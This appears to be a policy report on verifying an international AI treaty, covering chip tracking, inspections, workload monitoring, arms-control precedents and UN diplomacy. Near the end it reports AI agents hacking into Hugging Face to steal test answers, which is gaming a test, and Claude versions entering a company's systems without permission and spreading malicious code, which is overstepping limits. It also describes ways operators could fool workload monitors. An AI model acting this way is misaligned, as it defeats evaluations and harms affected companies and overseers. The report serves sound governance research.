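Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the compute cap. At the chip speed assumed for the MIRI draft treaty, 10,000 chips would exceed its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Two other proposals set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would take almost eight years to reach. Satellites could therefore help substantially in enforcing a high cap, but would be nearly useless on their own for a low one.

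These figures also hold only when nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because several data centres can share one training run, so finding each large building may not be enough. New chips also come from few places. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

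A register would give each chip an identity and record every sale and move. This would require little new technology and reveal mostly commercial information. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and today's chips may not protect that key from a state that can examine them in its own laboratory.

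Chips already sold are the bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If every new chip went straight into the register, governments would have to do this search only once, when the agreement began.

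### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start work soon after a treaty was signed. They would count the chips in declared data centres, compare a random sample with the register, and install cameras to check that none were removed. The sample could be small. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, checking 300 register entries would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

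Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them. They can easily confirm that a chip is switched off, but shutting down a data centre that trains models may also cut off millions of customers. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let governments turn them on again.

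Scher and Thiergart suggest a less drastic measure that needs only small changes to existing equipment. Engineers would divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, which takes little data, but could not efficiently exchange the huge amounts of data that large training runs normally require. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

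This is probably the best way to keep some AI services running during a pause that begins soon. It would hurt services that handle images and video, and it may not stay effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, but this way of training is improving.

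### Checking what the chips computed

If data centres are to keep working normally, inspectors need evidence of what the chips did. In one approach, similar to a financial audit, the owner records every job and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs to see whether they get the same result. Inspectors then add up the hours the verified jobs used. If these account for nearly all the time the chips were available, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

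Inspectors would have to account for very close to all chip time, because small errors at each site could add up. If they could not account for 2% of the time on a million chips, the missing time would equal 20,000 chips running full time, enough to reach the draft treaty's cap in under two days. But a cheater would find it hard to combine such scattered time.

Repeating a computing job to check a state's declaration also requires the job's code and often the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard these as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They propose a data centre that both sides trust, where a computer would do the checking and report only whether the declaration was true. Nobody has yet built one that the United States and China would both accept.

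Sensors could reduce the need to look at code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training a model or answering questions. A program learned the pattern of current during permitted work, then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated between training and permitted work, the program caught all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

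This is impressive because the program needed no examples of cheating to learn from. But it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if 10,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get more than 1,000 an hour. Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trained a model while the program was learning what permitted work looks like, the program could then miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Somebody would therefore have to supervise that learning stage, which might mean seeing the code briefly.

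Other researchers monitor the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record all data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. These records provide raw evidence for an audit but do not help find hidden chips.

Cryptography may eventually let an owner prove facts about a model without revealing it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on proofs that a particular answer came from a particular model, and suggests that they could help check compliance with pacing rules. Such a proof would show that the declared work was genuine, but inspectors would still have to rule out other work on the same chips or on chips they didn't know about.

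Researchers disagree about which claim to verify first. It is easier to show that chips are only running approved models (inference) than to show that a training run follows agreed rules. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mostly on inference checks. These suit a complete pause on training, whereas checks on training would let some of it continue. The choice of tools could therefore limit which treaties are possible. If only inference checks are ready, governments that would have preferred to slow training may have to choose between stopping it completely and having no agreement.

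Verifying total amounts of computation may not be enough either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that the amount of computation used for training, or its share of all computation, is little help in detecting whether a secret project is under way.

### Devices beside or inside chips

A device attached to a chip could continuously monitor the chip's computations and block any that are forbidden. In one design, a small secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a sealed box that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop this in one to two years and fit it to existing chips in about another year.

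Building the same functions into the chip would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If chip makers began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed to find faults, not to catch a dishonest owner. Its security features do not yet cover the large groups of chips that frontier training uses.

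These devices could detect more than any other method, and a good design would report only whether the owner had broken a rule. But both sides must trust whoever makes them. China and the United States would each worry that a device made by the other contained a hidden way to steal secrets or switch off data centres. Some designs deliberately include an off switch, so that a chip stops or slows down when its licence expires. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one authority this power. Several governments could share control of the licences, but nobody has worked out in detail how.

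Ansari does not think the devices must be impossible to break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals that reveal tampering, and a similar standard would be easier to reach for chips. That standard is sensible if inspectors visit often enough to find a broken seal before the owner finishes a forbidden training run.

### People who might talk

Secret projects need staff, some of whom may object. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people an 18% chance. Real colleagues influence and watch each other, so the true chances could be much lower.

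Interviews by foreign inspectors can reveal contradictions, but people can lie, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether they did. Interviews and lie detector tests might also expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. A whistleblower channel can limit this risk by accepting only reports of violations. Protecting whistleblowers is harder, especially in a state that treats such reports as treason.

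### Why research is harder to check

A ban on improving AI algorithms would be the hardest limit to verify, because a researcher can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper and co-wrote the MIRI draft, knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small.

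Some research does leave larger traces. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a big one, and some of the most important improvements show their full value only at scale. Few people have the right skills, which also makes them easier to watch. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

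The paper lists 28 measures: eight for secret projects, 12 for known AI organisations, five for monitored chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the measures, such as teaching researchers the rules, would not verify anything directly. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most useful against secret projects. States could pay informants a share of penalties, as the American financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of what it collects, and offer asylum to whistleblowers' families.

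In known organisations, AI systems could read research code and alert a human only when they found a likely violation. This would protect trade secrets better than having an inspector read everything, if both sides trusted the AI and knew it had been given all the code. Stricter options include permanent auditors, monitoring software on researchers' computers, and secure offices that ban personal phones.

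One clever proposal is to look for the results of forbidden research instead of the research itself. Someone who secretly finds a better training method will want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors review the code for training runs on every large cluster, they may recognise a method that nobody has declared. A secret cluster would escape this check, and Scher considers such clusters the hardest problem.

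Scher remains "uncertain about how easy it will be" to verify research restrictions and warns that governments could misuse these tools for political repression. Supporters of a halt long enough to need a research ban would therefore have to accept weak verification and a lot of surveillance.

### When training gets cheaper and AI does the research

As training becomes more efficient, outside observation is the first check to weaken. The MIRI draft assumes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run that once needed 10,000 chips would need about 370 three years later. Satellites might spot the larger site but not the smaller one. Tracking individual chips and fitting devices to them hold up better, because they work the same way however many chips a cheat needs. Even so, each missing chip would matter more, inspectors would have more sites to visit, and unrecorded chip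 hours would be 27 times as useful to a cheat after three years.

Automated AI research most weakens the verification methods that depend on people. A project that replaces 180 of its 200 researchers with AI has far fewer people who could report violations or be interviewed. Automated research also makes it less useful to check that chips run only approved models, because an approved model might be designing its successor. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on. They could use automated filters to detect AI research, but users may find ways to disguise it.

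AI could help inspectors too. It can read far more code than they can, and monitoring an AI system raises fewer privacy concerns than monitoring a person. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely hard for much more capable ones. This training would also do little against a state that can retrain the model.

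### Pilots in 2026, and what could work now

Engineers began to build and test some of these tools in 2026. Amodo, a hardware company, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is making a pilot system that records the data passing between chips on a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the results more credible than a company's own demonstration. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

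Some government money has so far gone to related problems. The *Scaling Trust* programme at ARIA, a British research agency, aims to let AI agents negotiate with and verify one another. It has nearly £50 million in funding, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page says that a public test arena will open in early 2027. Some of the technology may be useful for treaties, but checking another company's software agent is much easier than checking a hostile state. In August, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* urged the British government to fund tools for international agreements directly.

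Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected that agreements to share knowledge of AI risks or pool resources would be much easier to verify, and that detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very difficult to verify.

If the United States and China agreed to a pause tomorrow, they could send inspectors to large declared data centres, switch off chips or slow the connections between them, watch for new sites by satellite, and protect whistleblowers. These measures might be enough for a short pause in the largest training runs, if both governments accepted the intrusion and the loss of AI services. An agreement that slowed training but let it continue would need better records, sensors and trusted computers, which are probably still years away.

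The United States and China may also need to develop verification tools together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to make this research trustworthy to both sides. The two countries could begin joint tests before agreeing on any limits, using chips and models that neither government considers secret.

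## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technologies show?

Earlier treaties have a mixed record. Advocates of an AI agreement often cite nuclear arms control as proof that bitter rivals can limit a dangerous technology, and rivals have kept some agreements for decades. But the first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed within a year, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the treaty on biological weapons for nearly 20 years.

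*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is software, that private companies build it and that it changes very fast. Hatz replies that these differences can help show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The table compares frontier AI with the technologies that five earlier efforts tried to control.

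| Technology | Key input | Main developers | Civilian value | Does cheating show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs in 1946 | Uranium, which officials thought was rare | Governments | Mostly hoped for | Often not |
| Nuclear material today | Uranium and the plants that enrich it | Governments and power companies | Electricity and medicine | Usually, at declared sites |
| Long-range missiles | Large specialised factories | Governments and their contractors | Little | Usually, because launchers take years to build |
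| Biological weapons | Ordinary laboratory equipment | Governments | Vaccines and drugs use the same equipment | Often not |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Output of a small number of chemical companies | Companies | Refrigerators and spray cans | Yes, because the damage is slow |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips from a few makers | Companies | Large and growing | Large data centres show, but their work doesn't |

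### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations created a commission to study the control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the first detailed American proposal, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. Its drafters wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that none would gain much if the arrangement collapsed.

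Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan that June, made it tougher. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all bombs first and discuss controls afterwards.

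Neither side changed its position in the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and they wanted the bomb as a defence against the large Soviet army in Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have exposed Soviet secrets that an enemy could use in a war.

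Two parts of this story carry over well to AI. One is the dispute over who goes first. An AI agreement that began with a full count of chips might disadvantage China more than the United States, because it would reveal how many chips had been smuggled into China, which China could otherwise keep secret. The other is the danger of relying on a scarce input. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that uranium was much more common than people believed in 1946, so by the 1950s nobody could hope to control all the mines. Advanced chips are harder to produce than uranium ore, but an agreement that depends on a few chip makers will weaken if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

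In 1946 governments owned nearly all the important nuclear technology, and nuclear energy earned almost no money. Frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies. An American president who offered to stop frontier training today would be giving up those companies' main business, and their investors and customers would object.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that already had the weapons promised to pursue disarmament and not to pass them on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

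The superpowers agreed on the treaty because it mainly restricted other countries. According to a Nuclear Policy 101 lecture (2021), experts in the late 1950s worried less about countries like Iran than about American plans to share nuclear weapons with Germany and other NATO allies. Hatz describes an argument that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

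In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, though American and Soviet promises to protect their allies also gave those allies less reason to build their own.

The failures of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are just as relevant to AI. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s and missed a large secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A State Department analyst had warned in 1968 that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* recounts. Similarly, a country could build large data centres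 under an AI treaty and then withdraw to train whatever models it liked.

Military force can also make it harder to check what a country is doing. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that inspectors have been unable to work at those sites since. This is a serious concern for the MIRI draft treaty, which relies on military strikes as a last resort, because an attacker might know less about a country's remaining chips after striking a data centre than before.

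Chips, like uranium, are physical goods that inspectors can count, but they do not give off radiation that reveals them. A thief can also copy a trained model's weights and send them anywhere over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium, and inspecting chips cannot undo the theft.

This history only partly supports Bengio's 2023 claim that countries had regulated nuclear weapons and could do the same for AI. The NPT opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear weapons had already grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and build more.

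An AI agreement modeled on the NPT would let the United States and China go on training frontier models while everyone else promised not to. That is far from what Bengio asked of the Security Council, and it would not protect anyone from a mistake in an American or Chinese laboratory. The NPT better supports the narrower claim that two rivals can work together to keep a technology from spreading. An AI agreement would also need such cooperation, but only after the United States and China had agreed to limit themselves.

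### Limits on missiles

Inspections remained a problem long after Baruch. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests.

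Satellites then allowed each superpower to count the other's missile launchers without its permission. The 1972 SALT agreement froze the number of long-range launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, cut the long-range arsenals.

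The INF and START treaties added inspectors on the ground. For 13 years, Americans monitored what left a missile factory at Votkinsk, and their Soviet, later Russian, counterparts did the same at a factory in Utah. Banning a whole class of missiles made cheating easier to recognise, because a single forbidden missile was enough to prove a violation. Cheating would likewise be easier to recognise under a complete halt to large training runs than under a limit on their number.

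SALT shows the risk of limiting the wrong thing, because it capped launchers but not the warheads on each missile. In the first half of the 1970s the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three each, which added 1,100 warheads without adding launchers. The Soviet Union soon did something similar, and the arms race continued into the mid-1980s. AI companies under a compute cap would have the same incentive to get more out of each permitted operation.

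Amodei, who compares an AI speed limit to these treaties, wrote that missile caps "limited the potential for destruction while preserving each country's deterrent", ABC News reported. He is right about the deterrent. Suppose 100 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of a country's warheads. A country with 1,000 warheads would still have the 100 it needs, so it gains little from building another 1,000 and can accept a cap.

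Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off in this way, but they see no obvious point at which the value of better AI would level off. Daley adds that if a large lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to accept even monitoring. Amodei also gives SALT too much credit in his claim about destruction, since the big reductions came only with INF, START and the end of the Cold War.

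A speed limit on AI would also differ from a missile cap in that it would slow development without setting a maximum. If the United States and China both halved their speed, a follower six months behind would take about a year to reach the leader's current position, other things being equal. The leader would keep its advantage, and both would still reach the most dangerous capabilities, but later.

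Amodei's comparison is stronger because both countries already have nuclear weapons. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by making submarines easier to find, and slower AI progress would give each side more time to notice and respond. Even so, the comparison is weak evidence that rivals would keep to a limit on the pace of AI development.

The missile treaties have not lasted either. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Finke notes that Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, and accused the United States of breaking it. New START expired in February 2026.

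### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its negotiators had an easier task than most because few generals valued the weapons highly, and President Nixon had already renounced America's in 1969. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

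After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme and hid much of it in a civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and officially worked on drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

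This weakens the hope that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. If 10,000 of the programme's workers understood its purpose and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would have been about 100 reports a year. But the authorities isolated and watched the staff, and people could not easily leave the country. An authoritarian state could probably do the same to hide an AI project.

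A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because a small laboratory can do harmful and harmless work with the same equipment. Limits on AI research would be hard to verify for a similar reason, since a few chips are enough to test many new algorithms. A frontier training run needs a site that is much harder to hide, so governments could verify compliance with a cap on training better than they can with the Biological Weapons Convention.

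Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001. The talks failed after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose American companies' secrets. AI developers have equally valuable secrets and could make the same argument.

The Biological Weapons Convention still does some good. No government openly defends having biological weapons, and the stigma attached to them makes it harder to recruit scientists or admit to a programme. A red line on AI without inspections could create a similar stigma, but rivals should not rely on it to stop a government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating.

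### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals causing most of the damage, and poorer countries got ten more years. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

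Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its own production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check the totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Several years of cheating did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly, but a secret AI project could be finished in that time, before anyone found it.

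The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the five precedents. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it covers, and the ozone layer is recovering. It succeeded partly because companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, supported international limits in 1986, a year before the protocol. Several AI companies now support some kind of limit, but they have no safer product that does the same job as a frontier model. Bengio's Scientist AI might become one if it worked at the scale of a frontier model, and a ban on more dangerous methods would then be much easier to accept.

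The protocol's trade restrictions are a better model for AI. Countries outside the protocol lost access to part of the market, which gave them a reason to join. Countries that make advanced chips could give others a similar reason to join an AI agreement.

### How long agreements take

The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* begins with an Irish proposal at the United Nations in October 1958. The table counts from that date for the NPT, and from the start of formal talks or the first draft for the other treaties.

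| Agreement | Start | Signing | Time taken | Crisis beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | January 1946 | Never | Failed after 11 months | Atomic bombings of 1945 |
| NPT | October 1958 | July 1968 | Almost 10 years | None at the start, but the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962 |
| SALT and ABM Treaty | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2.5 years | None immediately before |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | A dispute over new missiles in Europe |
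| START | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years | None immediately before |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | Under 3 years | None |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | 9 months | Discovery of the ozone hole, reported in 1985 |

The Montreal Protocol was harder to reach than its nine months of negotiation suggest. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments began discussing a wider ozone agreement in 1982. They signed that agreement, the Vienna Convention, in 1985, but it did not require any cuts. Treaties also take time to enter into force after they are signed. The NPT took another 20 months, and the Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years.

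These negotiations were slow compared with the growth of frontier AI. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will become about 56 times bigger in the 2.5 years that SALT took, and more than three times bigger in nine months. A cap that seemed reasonable when talks began could be badly out of date by the time countries signed. Finke contrasts this with ozone, which was disappearing slowly enough for governments to study the problem before they acted, and Finke's plan for AI therefore starts with the cap.

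Contrary to common belief, governments have reached agreements on dangerous technologies without a disaster first. No crisis prompted the Biological Weapons Convention, while the Baruch Plan failed even though it followed the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A crisis can speed up agreement, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and on the partial test ban two months after that.

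The final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks because the two sides had been arguing about tests for nearly five years and knew what each could accept. New START took only about a year, partly because its negotiators could build on START's inspection rules. Zaidi and Dafoe found that a sense of crisis can make radical proposals politically possible, but that support for them may not last. If an AI accident creates a similar sense of crisis, governments that have already drafted an agreement and tested ways to check compliance will have a much better chance of adopting it while support lasts.

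## What have the summits and the United Nations produced?

Since 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at international summits and at the United Nations. They have made voluntary promises and set up a scientific panel, but they have not agreed on a binding limit for any frontier model.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 countries that attended signed a declaration accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and agreeing to study the risks together. Later hosts chose different subjects, and the United States and China did not always sign the declarations.

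| Summit | What governments promised | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier AI together and base policies on them | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No country that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the European Union | China, which took part in the talks |
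| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive, sustainable and safe | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither of the two leading AI powers |

The most demanding promise came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own level and judged its own models, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise.

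In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation, while British officials thought the text was vague about global governance and too thin on national security. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American officials had not yet rejected global governance outright. They rejected it at the Security Council that September.

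As the number of signatories grew from 28 to more than 80, governments promised less about frontier AI, partly because larger groups find it harder to agree on anything strict and partly because two of the hosts, France and India, wanted to talk about investment and access. The summits have no inspectors, so a government that ignores its promise may at worst be questioned about it at the next summit.

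### The Panel and the Dialogue

The United Nations moved more slowly but created bodies that outlast a single meeting. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS traces both to a UN advisory group's proposal of September 2024. Spain and Costa Rica then led many months of negotiations before the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes that the resolution is not binding.

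The Panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than if different people had led them.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, one of its central findings is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the Panel's finding that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The Panel also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental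 illness. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act on it.

That warning favours acting early, but Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they feared that governments would treat the evidence as political. The report also leaves out military AI. This restraint probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept the same facts, but it also allows a government to welcome the report and do nothing.

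The Panel can also respond to events between its yearly reports. In September, it published a brief on the attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face about two months earlier. Diplomats arriving in New York therefore had an account that did not come from either company.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments took part alongside companies, academics and campaigners. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

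Some officials and experts told Tanner and colleagues that they saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the Panel has a mandate for three years.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
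| AI summits | Governments and companies invited by the host | Publish declarations and collect promises | Bind anyone or check compliance |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Assess evidence and publish reports | Make governments or companies act |
| Global Dialogue | All member states, companies and civil society | Compare policies and air disagreements | Adopt rules |
| General Assembly | All member states | Create bodies and start treaty talks | Bind states through a resolution on AI |
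| Secretary-General | One official, supported by UN staff | Propose ideas and call meetings | Decide for member states |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Bind all member states and impose sanctions | Adopt a measure that a permanent member vetoes |

Only the Security Council could impose a limit on every country without asking each to ratify it. In 2004, it ordered all states to pass laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could likewise order every country to forbid using AI to build such weapons. The 2004 order suited all five permanent members, but a cap on AI training would restrict American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto it.

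### The Council hears the companies

Britain arranged the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States arranged the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

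France called the meeting while holding the Council's rotating presidency. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) includes French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot's explanation for calling it. He cited two sets of accidents that summer, both involving companies that had promised to make their models more secure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to spread malicious code using false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every such incident.

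The Council deals with threats to peace, so France also had to show that AI fell within the Council's mandate. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the argument that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. This is a stronger legal basis than the break-in, which harmed a private company and threatened no country. But the argument fits misuse better than loss of control, and France was worried about both.

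Barrot chaired the meeting and invited four speakers. Bengio asked for licences and proof of safety, among other things. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video.

Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. This sounds close to Bengio's burden of proof, but Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) mentions no request from Altman for a licence or an outside judge. He wanted common international standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and a quick, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

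According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman added that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. That is a fair principle, but OpenAI will judge its own evidence until governments decide what counts as strong evidence.

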